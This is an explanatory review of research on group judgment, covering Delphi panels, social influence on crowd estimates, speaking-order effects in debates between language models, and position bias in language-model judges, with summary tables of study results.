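One experiment compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered ten questions by one method and ten by the other. The discussions were fairly disciplined. Each group chose a leader at random, listed what it knew, worked out the answer in several ways and then tried to agree. The median from the questionnaires was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion result was closer on the other 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

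Dalkey also describes an experiment by Campbell on forecasts of 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that used whatever method they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the indices face to face. Discussion made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases, but improved those of the other groups in six of nine. These numbers are small, but they suggest that discussion may help less once a group has exchanged estimates.

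In 1999, Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments that had accumulated by then:

| Delphi compared with | Studies favouring Delphi | Studies against | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging independent answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The 12 to 2 result is weaker than it looks. Rowe and Wright's later chapter, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), lists the studies behind it. Only five of the twelve reported a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In the other seven, the gain was not significant, appeared on most questions but not all, or depended on the conditions. In Jolson and Rossow (1971), for example, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on others.

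This fits the idea that feedback helps only when a panellist knows something useful. In one of the two studies that found a tie, by Janet Sniezek, the panellists all had the same information and so had little to learn from one another. Copies of one language model that read the same prompt would be in a similar position.

Most of the experiments used simplified versions of Delphi. Real panels consist of experts, who may spend the first round working out which questions to ask. Laboratory panels usually consist of students who answer ready-made questions two or three times and see only averages. Rowe and Wright think these experiments may understate how well the method works, since people who know nothing about a subject can only move towards the average of other uninformed guesses.

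### Whether anonymity is the active ingredient

Delphi's advantage over meetings could come from anonymity, but comparing the two can't show this because meetings also differ in other ways. People in meetings talk in turn, interrupt one another and usually have to agree on an answer. A direct test would give two panels the same questions, feedback and number of rounds, but attach names to the answers in only one panel. Rowe and Wright noted in 2001 that few studies had directly examined how changes to the procedure affect Delphi's results, because most variation in the procedure was unplanned and occurred between studies.

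The nominal group technique comes closer to such a test. Members write private estimates, discuss them face to face and then write private estimates again, so the discussion is not anonymous but the final answers are. Of the six studies that Rowe and Wright cite, two found the nominal groups more accurate, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. If anonymity during the exchange were essential, Delphi should usually have won. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of anonymity, because live discussion also lets people ask questions and explain themselves, which could offset any harm from knowing who said what.

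There is better evidence that anonymity is not enough to keep people's answers independent. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put participants in separate cubicles, allowed no conversation and paid them only for accuracy, so nobody could gain by agreeing with the group. Participants still moved towards one another's estimates. Some of this movement was probably sensible, since other people's estimates contain information. Hiding names therefore removes only one of the reasons people have for following a group.

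### The median as an anchor

In Dalkey's data, the further a student's first answer was from the reported median, the more likely the student was to change it and the larger the change tended to be. Many students moved exactly to the nearer end of the reported middle range, which suggests that they used the printed numbers as targets.

Dalkey compared the students' revisions to the effect of two forces, one pulling towards the median and a much weaker one pulling towards the truth. The evidence for the weaker force is that, among students equally far from the median, those whose first answers were further from the truth made larger changes. They seem to have had some knowledge that their first answers did not reflect.

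Panellists who move towards the median may be updating sensibly rather than anchoring, because the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and usually closer than most of them. Distinguishing the two would require a test like Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, using a number that panellists know to be random.

Even a justified pull toward the group's answer makes the final answers harder to interpret. In the first round, the average error of the median rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so the spread was a good guide to accuracy. After feedback, the spread shrank much more than the error did, so someone who saw only the final answers would think the panel more reliable than it was. The median became more accurate on 89 of the 220 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged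 too much, and proposed telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, which would give them no number to move toward.

Organisers can also show panellists each other's reasons instead of the median. Rowe and Wright tested this in a 1996 experiment with three kinds of panel. One answered again without feedback, another saw means and medians, and the third saw the other panellists' reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the panels that saw reasons. Their members changed their forecasts less often than members of the other panels, but the changes they made tended to be towards the truth. Rowe and Wright infer that people feel more pressure to follow a group's answer than its arguments, but benefit more from following the arguments.

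In the RAND experiments, Dalkey had found no benefit from sharing reasons, which may be due to differences between the two designs. Dalkey showed participants the reasons alongside the medians, so they could still move towards the medians, and collected reasons only from people whose answers lay outside the middle range. Rowe and Wright collected reasons from everyone and withheld the medians. Their result is more relevant to a panel trying to avoid anchoring, though it comes from a single experiment.

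Some of the gain might also come from thinking about a question twice. In two early studies that Rowe and Wright cite, people who answered again without any feedback did at least as well as Delphi panels. But in a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, both statistics and arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback, according to *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014).

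### Narrower but no more accurate

The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues is the best-known evidence that seeing other people's estimates can do harm. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of 12. Each student estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and gave five successive answers to each question. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

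Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other people's estimates, the spread of their answers fell sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. They measured the group's answer by the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to very large guesses than an ordinary average. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. In a group of 12, it would ideally lie between the sixth and seventh highest estimates, but when students had seen others' estimates, it was about one place further out than in the control condition. The students nevertheless became more confident.

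The groups that saw averages received a poor summary of the guesses. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, and the median first guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the average to 2,644. Because most guesses were too low, the inflated averages pulled them in the right direction, and Lorenz and colleagues think this explains a slight fall in the group's error. With different questions, the error could have risen. Delphi studies usually report the median, which avoids this distortion.

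Individual students did benefit from the exchange. For any set of estimates, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates. So if the variance falls and the error of the mean stays the same, the individuals become more accurate on average. Suppose the engineers' job takes 40 hours. Their first estimates have a mean of 29 and an average squared error of 845. If every engineer moved halfway towards 29, the mean would stay the same, but the average squared error would fall to 302. Each exchange of this kind helps someone who relies on a randomly chosen member, but not someone who could have averaged the first estimates.

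### Who moves and who stays

A group's average estimate improves if those who know more change their answers less. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this by controlling who could see whose estimates. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, in which everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralised network, in which everyone saw one central person's estimate, or a control group with no contact. The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks, while centralised influence undermined accuracy.

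Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and give 90, 50 and 40. Their average is 60. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the group's average is still 60. If only the person who said 90 refuses to move, it rises to 67.5. If only the person who said 40 refuses, it falls to 55. In the 2017 experiment, people with more accurate first estimates made smaller revisions, so the decentralised groups moved towards the truth. Dalkey had already noticed in 1969 that students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them.

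In a centralised network, the group's average moves towards the central person's estimate. In the example, only the person who said 90 is on the same side of the average as the truth, so a central person chosen at random would make the group's average less accurate two times out of three. The first speaker in a meeting may have a similar influence, in which case a random speaking order would also leave it to chance whether the group's estimate gets better or worse.

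Decentralised exchange has not reliably improved group estimates. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) ran a new experiment with 4,000 people in groups of 20, and half the groups exchanged only numbers. In these groups, the program shuffled the order of the other members' estimates separately for each person, which should have cancelled out any effect of reading order. The average estimate improved in 45 of 100 trials, no better than chance. In this experiment too, groups improved when the more accurate members revised less, and got worse when the less accurate members did. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a group's estimate by using differences in how its members respond to influence. The results from Becker and colleagues suggest that an organiser should first check, on questions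 with known answers, that the stubborn members are usually the accurate ones.

How evenly influence should be spread can depend on the group's first guesses. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with influence concentrated in a few people when a few first guesses were far higher than the rest, and with influence spread evenly when the guesses were more symmetrical. With guesses like those about Swiss population density, the mean is so far off that a randomly chosen person is often closer to the truth. The finding is therefore as much a reason to avoid the mean as to avoid equal influence, and it matters less for a panel that reports the median.

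### Discussion between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is meant to combine the independence of Delphi with the benefits of conversation. Panellists study the question and make a private estimate, discuss their reasons and differences, and then make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus.

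Hartmann and Rafiee Rad describe the protocol as a modified Delphi method and cite Mark Burgman's finding that it often works very well. Burgman concludes that groups outperform individuals "consistently and by a considerable margin". That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the discussion, because an average of independent estimates also tends to outperform individuals. Isolating it requires comparing the average of the estimates made after the discussion with the average of those made before it.

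Two experiments with the same sequence of steps allow that comparison, although neither tested the IDEA protocol. Gürçay and colleagues gave students 16 questions and had groups of 8 to 10 discuss each one for 90 seconds in an online chat. After the discussion, the students' individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 questions, while students who answered twice on their own did not improve significantly on any.

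In their 2020 study, Becker and colleagues reanalysed these discussions and found that the group's average had improved in only 55% of trials, which could have been due to chance. The two results are compatible for the same reason that Lorenz's students could become more accurate while their groups did not. Discussion helped the individuals but was of little benefit to an organiser who planned to average their answers anyway.

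The other half of the groups in the 2020 experiment discussed a question in a chat room for three minutes between their private estimates. The average improved in 54% of trials, but the rate varied widely between questions. Discussion improved the average 69% of the time when most members started on the same side of the average as the truth, but only 40% of the time when most started on the other side. Groups that exchanged only numbers showed little such difference.

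The reason seems to be that a few people dominate a conversation. Groups were significantly more likely to improve when the first estimate of the member who wrote the most messages was on the same side of the group's average as the true answer. But talkative members were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so whether they led the group toward the truth was largely chance. Becker and colleagues recommend equal participation, or dividing a large group into small, overlapping ones so that nobody can dominate the whole group.

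Equal participation would not remove the effect of speaking order. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad point out that participants in any real exchange have to present their arguments one after another, so the first speaker's advantage can return in the discussion between the two private estimates. An organiser can check whether discussion made the panel less accurate by comparing the averages of the first and second estimates on past questions with known answers. For the kinds of question on which it did, the organiser can use the average of the first estimates.

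## Experiments in which models deliberate with each other

Xu and colleagues had teams of language models hold every discussion twice, once with the team's strongest member speaking first and once with it speaking last. A program can start each model afresh, so the models had no memory of one discussion when they held the other, whereas people would remember it.

### A strong model in the first or last seat

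Each team had one stronger model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and two copies of a weaker one. The weaker model was one of five from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, which made ten pairings. The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA contain graduate-level questions, and AQuA-RAT consists of algebra problems. The models took turns in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers became the team's answer.

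Over all pairings, moving the strong model from the last seat to the first raised its influence, the share of disagreements its answer won, from 58.8% to 79.8%, and the group's accuracy by about two points. The results varied between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Influence, strong model first | Influence, strong model last | Accuracy, first | Accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
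| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

The strong model had more influence in the first seat in all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, though the difference was tiny in one. Accuracy was higher with the strong model first in 30 combinations, lower in 8 and the same in 2.

Speaking order mattered most when the models were close in ability. Using a fitted statistical model, Xu and colleagues estimated that speaking first would add about 25 percentage points of influence if the strong model is 10 points more accurate alone, and about 18 if it is 30 points more accurate. The most extreme case was Gemini 2.5 Flash with two copies of the smaller Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA. Flash's answer prevailed 80% of the time when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last.

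Deliberation was useful even in the worse of the two orders, when the strong model went last. The strong model still did better than it would have in a secret vote, where the two weaker copies would usually have outvoted it on these questions. The groups also scored about four points higher than the strong model did alone.

### What changed along with the seat

Xu and colleagues call their result a first-speaker bias, but the comparison changes two things at once. When the strong model speaks last, it loses the first turn and also follows two copies of a single model. Those copies will usually agree, so it has to contradict both. When it speaks first, the next model hears only one answer and has not yet given its own. If that model agrees, the strong model already has a majority.

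A third order, with the strong model between the two copies, would help separate these explanations, because the strong model would have heard one opposing answer before speaking instead of two. If its influence stayed close to 80%, the main handicap of speaking last would be getting outnumbered, and if it fell to about 59%, the main handicap would be not speaking first. Xu and colleagues did not run this order. They kept the two copies next to each other so that the second always replied directly to the first.

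The prompt's wording may also have added to the effect. Every speaker after the first received the earlier answers as advice, with a request for "an updated answer". In the first round, these speakers had no answer of their own to update, so the wording may have encouraged them to start from someone else's.

### A less agreeable last speaker

One SuperGPQA question asks how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two copies of Flash-Lite that had chosen the thickness of the key, it agreed with them and never mentioned the answer it had given alone. The group stayed with the wrong answer for all four rounds.

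Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving some models a personality. They told models with low agreeableness to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". They told models with high agreeableness to accommodate the others and lean towards compromise. Given the low-agreeableness prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash defended the shaft diameter, and both copies of Flash-Lite switched to that answer in the second round.

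The researchers tested the prompts only with the strong model speaking last:

| Personality prompt | Strong model's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong model less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong model more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weak models less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Weak models more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong model less agreeable, weak models more | 71.4% | 67.2% |

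Making the strong model less agreeable restored almost half of the influence it had lost by speaking last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weak models more agreeable as well further increased the strong model's influence but lowered accuracy, probably because the weak models then gave up some correct answers.

This remedy requires knowing which model is stronger, and anyone who knows that can instead let the stronger model speak first, which worked slightly better. The remedy is more useful when the order can't be changed, for example because the strong model's job is to review what the others have written.

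The explicit instructions seem to matter more than the personality. Xu and colleagues ran a check with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash in which they told the strong model to have low or high agreeableness but left out the instructions about updating. The gap in influence between the two settings was about 4 points across the four benchmarks, compared with 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond when the same pairing had the full prompts. Prompts for either high or low extraversion mostly changed how much the models wrote, and the side that received them lost three to four points of influence.

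### Independent answers in a different order

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite advantage. In their experiments, ten copies of a model answered a question independently, then each received a list of the others' answers and answered again. Only the order of the list varied. When the researchers used the answer key to put the correct answers at the end, an arrangement they call "Truth Last", accuracy rose by as much as 24 percentage points compared with an ordinary debate. For some stronger models, it rose little or not at all.

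A further test shows how strong the pull of the last answers can be. Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to each of three puzzles about the order of seven objects. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read all 80 solutions to a puzzle and then answered:

| Puzzle | Right when the incorrect solutions came last | Right when the correct solutions came last |
|---|---|---|
| Antique cars | 0% | 94% |
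| Fruit prices | 4% | 100% |
| Books on a shelf | 2% | 78% |

Fewer than 40 solutions also had this effect. When only 10 correct solutions followed 40 incorrect ones, the model still answered the three puzzles correctly 62%, 94% and 52% of the time. Three puzzles are a small sample and few panels have 80 members, so these figures show what can happen in an extreme case.

Developers who need a panel's opinion don't have an answer key, so Zhang and colleagues propose Multi-Agent Debate Consistency, which uses agreement between models as a stand-in for correctness. After each round, the program scores each answer by how many other models gave the same one, and puts the highest-scoring answers last.

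The method can reinforce a mistaken majority. In the example of the car's average speed, B and C agree on the wrong answer, so the method puts their answers last and A's correct answer first. Truth Last would put A's answer last. A correct minority gains most from the last place, but the method gives that place to the majority.

Its gains were accordingly smaller:

| Model and task | Vote on independent answers | Ordinary debate | Most common answers last | Correct answers last |
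|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, geometry | 28.8% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logic | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

This table includes the three largest gains from reordering, which were 9 to 10 points. In each of these cases, ordinary debate had been less accurate than a simple vote on independent answers, and reordering brought accuracy back to roughly the level of that vote. In the other combinations of model and task, reordering gained less than four points. It beat the simple vote in most combinations, though often narrowly.

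### How both findings can be true

Xu and colleagues found that speaking first helps, while Zhang and colleagues found that coming last helps. The findings are compatible because the experiments vary different things. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the models take fixed turns, so the first speaker can change what the others write. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the models all write their answers before reading any others, so the order can only change how much weight each answer gets.

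An answer can benefit from coming last only if a model states it. In the question about the key, Gemini 2.5 Flash spoke last in the first round, so its answer would have been the most recent one when the first copy of Flash-Lite spoke again, but Flash had already given up the correct answer. When the low-agreeableness prompt kept that answer in the discussion, both copies of Flash-Lite adopted it in the next round. They may simply have found the argument convincing, but the result is also what we would expect if the models give extra weight to late answers.

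*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* provides more evidence that models are easiest to sway before they have answered. In this 2025 study, models from the GPT and Claude families gave verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas. When they answered simultaneously, GPT tended to stick to its verdict. When they took turns and Claude went first, the two agreed within the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT went first, they did so 40% of the time, so the effect of speaking first also depends on which model speaks second.

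Who speaks second can also matter. In debates among three models, when GPT spoke first and Claude third, GPT steered more than 70% of the dilemmas towards a verdict that the person had done nothing wrong. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second, probably because Claude's objections then came before the other model had taken a position rather than after.

### How long an early lead lasts

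In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American and debate subjects such as abortion and gun violence. They ran all six possible speaking orders. Each speaker made an opening statement, took part in ten rounds and gave closing remarks. Another model rated every statement on a seven-point scale of agreement with a political claim.

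Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on the average ratings for abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three speakers started out further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral speaker had opened. Bandaru and colleagues don't give the size of the early shifts in scale points.

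Discussion alone may not explain why the effect faded. In a separate test, Bandaru and colleagues replaced the closing statement with an ordinary round and found that the speakers' positions moved less at the end. Announcing the end may therefore have brought the speakers to similar positions regardless of the order. Their assigned political identities could also have drawn them back. Neither influence was present in Xu and colleagues' teams, where the first speaker's advantage was still large after four rounds.

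In debates between two models, the opener's advantage can last to the end. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, studied how rudeness affects arguments. They told pairs of models to convince each other on questions such as whether museums should be free, and made some of them abusive. The debate went on until the two agreed, with no outside judge. The opener won more often than chance with all three models:

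| Model | Opener argues in favour | Opener argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 62% |

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the first argument acts as an anchor and that training makes models too ready to agree. Part of the advantage may come from the rules, because the opener cannot give in on the first turn and the other side therefore gets the first chance. If both were equally likely to give in on every later turn, the opener would win about 54% of debates that last eight turns on average. Most observed advantages are well above that, though the rules could produce a larger advantage if concessions cluster around a particular turn. The questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the opener's advantage makes decisions worse.

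### Tasks that favour later speakers

Speaking first is a disadvantage when the other speakers have information the first speaker needs. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) describes simulated meetings in which three models plan a trip. The researchers ran 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict between the travellers' preferences, and repeated each meeting with the seats rotated. When the preferences conflicted at least partly, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. When the preferences matched, speaking order made no significant difference.

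Later speakers could tailor their proposals to preferences the others had already stated. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for their preferences. By contrast, models answering an exam question all have the same text from the start, so waiting gives them other models' opinions but no new facts.

*CalBench* (2026) found that when models negotiated meeting times, speaking first or later gave no advantage in the quality of the outcome. The cost of the resulting schedule, compared with the best possible one, averaged 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Speaking first mainly affected how private the models' calendars stayed.

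### Models that change their minds alone

A model that changes its answer after reading others may not have done so because of them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions independently, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On these questions, the researchers asked each copy again in three separate conditions, always starting from its first answer:

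| What each copy saw | Copies that changed their answer | Copies that were right | Majority vote right, all 4,900 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Also the others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Also the others' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

If the copies had not also reconsidered alone, every change they made after seeing the others' answers would look like social influence. More than half of those changes came from copies that also changed when alone, though not always to the same answer. Of the copies that kept their answer when alone, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer after seeing the others', which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

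Discussion made the group no more accurate than reconsidering alone. The majority was right on 76.22% of questions at first and on 77.35% after the copies reconsidered, whether or not they had read one another's reasoning. Discussion corrected 107 group answers that were wrong after reconsidering alone, but it led to wrong answers on another 107 that had been right. It also used 57% more text. The copies all came from one model and exchanged answers only once, so they had less to learn from one another than a mixed team would.

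Models vary greatly in how often they change their answers without seeing any others. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer 12% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 74%. Seeing the other copies' answers seems to have made Qwen3-Plus less likely to change, lowering its rate to 48%. The wording of the request also matters. On a different set of questions, asking GPT-4o to "reconsider" produced almost twice as many changes as asking it to answer again.

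Because of this instability, when a group answers the same question differently in two speaking orders, the cause may be chance, and only repeated runs in the same order can show how likely that is. Chance can't easily explain a difference in averages over thousands of discussions, because random changes should affect both orders about equally. It is therefore unlikely to explain Xu and colleagues' 21-point shift.

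Hao and colleagues' data support the suspicion that being outnumbered explains part of that shift. They looked at copies that had the right answer and kept it when alone. When such a copy saw the answers of four other copies, it gave up the right answer only 6% of the time if three of them agreed with it. If none agreed, it did so 68% of the time, and 96% of the time when it also read their reasons. A strong model that speaks after two opponents that agree with each other is in a similar position.

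Hao and colleagues also shuffled the order in which each copy saw the others' answers. Strict conformity on GPQA Diamond barely changed, from 29.2% to 27.2%, and they conclude that position bias was minimal. But shuffling is a weak test of position bias, because if the original order was unrelated to which answers were correct, even a strong preference for the last answer could leave the overall rate unchanged. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in accuracy between fixed and random orders, although putting the correct answers last made a large difference.

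Encouraging models to stay independent helped only when the researchers knew which ones were right. Hao and colleagues used a statistical model to find the copies most likely to switch answers and gave them a prompt meant to keep them independent. These copies made fewer harmful switches but also fewer helpful ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When the researchers used the answer key to select copies that were right and at high risk of switching, a similar prompt raised those copies' accuracy by 15 points. Similarly, low agreeableness helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments when they gave it to the model they knew to be better, but accuracy fell when they gave it to the weaker models.

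### Models on a jury

Some models hardly ever change position, especially if the prompt has assigned them one. For *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) cast twelve copies of a model as the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Each copy received its character's biography, manner of speaking and main arguments. In most runs, the prompts also assigned the initial votes, eleven for guilty and one for not guilty.

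In 17 of 18 runs, the jury failed to reach a verdict. Ersoz counted how many votes changed per run, on average over three runs:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned initial votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Assigned votes and an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The only verdict, an acquittal, came from Llama 4 Scout without assigned votes. With three runs per condition, this could be chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about speaking order, because a model chose who spoke next.

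Ersoz attributes the deadlocks to anchoring, and suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because its developer trained it more heavily on human preferences. But GPT-4o readily changed its answers in Hao and colleagues' experiment. The jurors' instructions are a more likely explanation, because an assigned vote is part of the character a model has to play. Keeping that vote may only show that the model follows its prompt. Removing the vote did not remove the characters' opinions, and one juror was still described as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty".

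*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) studied models as individual jurors, without a discussion or assigned votes. Twenty models judged 500 invented criminal cases with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same when the statement was added. Wu compares this to human jurors who make up their minds early. But a verdict can also stay the same because the statement adds little to the evidence, so stable verdicts alone don't show anchoring.

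A developer who assigns fixed opinions to the members of a review panel may therefore see little effect from speaking order, but also little deliberation.

### Results by protocol

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

| Study | Protocol | What varied | Direction and size of effect |
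|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed turns, four rounds | Strong model first or last | First seat: influence up 21 points, accuracy up 2.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed turns, strong model last | Strong model less agreeable | Influence up 9.6 points, accuracy up 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Independent answers, then one simultaneous round | Correct answers last in the list | Accuracy up by 0 to 24 points |
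| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Most common answers last in the list | Accuracy up by 0 to 10 points |
| *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* | Fixed turns, two models | Claude or GPT first | Agreement in the first round: nearly 90% with Claude first, 40% with GPT first |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Fixed turns, twelve statements each | All six orders of three speakers | Early shift towards a partisan opener, mostly gone by the closing remarks |
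| Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold | Two models alternate until they agree | Who opens | Opener wins 58% to 69% |
| *AI Tour Meeting* | Fixed turns, conflicting preferences | Rotated seats | Groups accept later speakers' proposals more often |
| *CalBench* | Fixed turns, scheduling | First speaker or later speaker | No significant difference in cost |
| Hao and colleagues | Independent answers, then one simultaneous round | Shuffled order of the others' answers | Strict conformity down 2 points |
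| Ersoz | Twelve jurors, a model picks the next speaker | Assigned initial votes removed | Changed votes per run: 1.0 to 0.7 (GPT-4o), 2.0 to 3.3 (Llama 4 Scout) |

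## Experiments in which a judge hears two sides

A judge that compares two finished answers only reads them, whereas models that deliberate also write answers. If the judge's verdict changes when their order is reversed, the cause is either position bias or chance.

### Two answers on a page

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described position bias in 2023, in the work that popularised language models as judges. Simple arithmetic shows why it is strongest between answers of similar quality, a finding that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* credits to Shi and colleagues. Suppose a judge's bias triples the odds that it picks whichever answer comes second:

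| Chance of picking the better answer without the bias | When the better answer comes second | When the better answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 33% |
| 75% | 90% | 50% |
| 98% | 99% | 94% |

The bias is equally strong in every row, but in the last one it changes almost no verdicts. A benchmark full of pairs in which one reply is clearly better will therefore make a biased judge look fair, and a comparison between judges means little unless they all read the same pairs. In training, developers often have a judge compare two replies from the same model, and these tend to be close in quality, so the bias can affect more of the verdicts.

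Judges differ widely in how much the order of answers affects their verdicts, even on the same pairs. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. The first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, so answers in the position Qwen favoured won about 69% of the time. Small, cheap models were generally the most biased. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the least biased judge, the difference was 12.5 points. The study had predicted a difference below 5 points for three models that reason at length before answering, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, at 3.8 points.

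Those distances don't reveal which place a judge favours. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the directions separately for three judges that compared machine-written news summaries in both orders. The table covers only pairs on which the judge failed to stick to one summary after the swap:

| Judge | Pairs affected | Chose the first both times | Chose the second both times | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
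| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three leaned towards the second summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost without exception.

In another test, GPT-4o mini seemed to lean the other way, toward the answer listed first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. With GPT-4o mini, the first answer won the majority on 21 questions, which would be unusual by chance. With GPT-4.1 mini it did so on 17, a result that chance could easily produce.

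These counts are hard to interpret, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4o mini's bias reverses from one task to another. Yagubyan describes the order as random in each trial, so a judge that always preferred the same answer would have picked the one shown first about half the time. On a typical question, however, the judges gave the same verdict in about 95% of trials. The tally may therefore have recorded which answer won rather than which position won, and some of the apparent bias could reflect a difference in quality between the answers.

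The repeated trials are more useful for showing that judges are inconsistent. On average, judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of trials. If a judge departs from its usual verdict 10% of the time by chance, two runs will disagree 18% of the time even if the answers stay in the same order. Chance may therefore explain some of the verdicts that *LLMAdBench* counted as changing when the answers were swapped. A tester can find out how many by also repeating the comparison in the same order.

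Order can affect even a judge that grades a single answer, because a scoring guide lists its options one after another. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged five-point guides in ten ways, so that each score appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. Each model favored the same end of the list on all four datasets. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference, so two models from one developer can differ here too. When the judges ranked several answers to a prompt, changing only the order of the options changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

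### The second speaker in a moral debate

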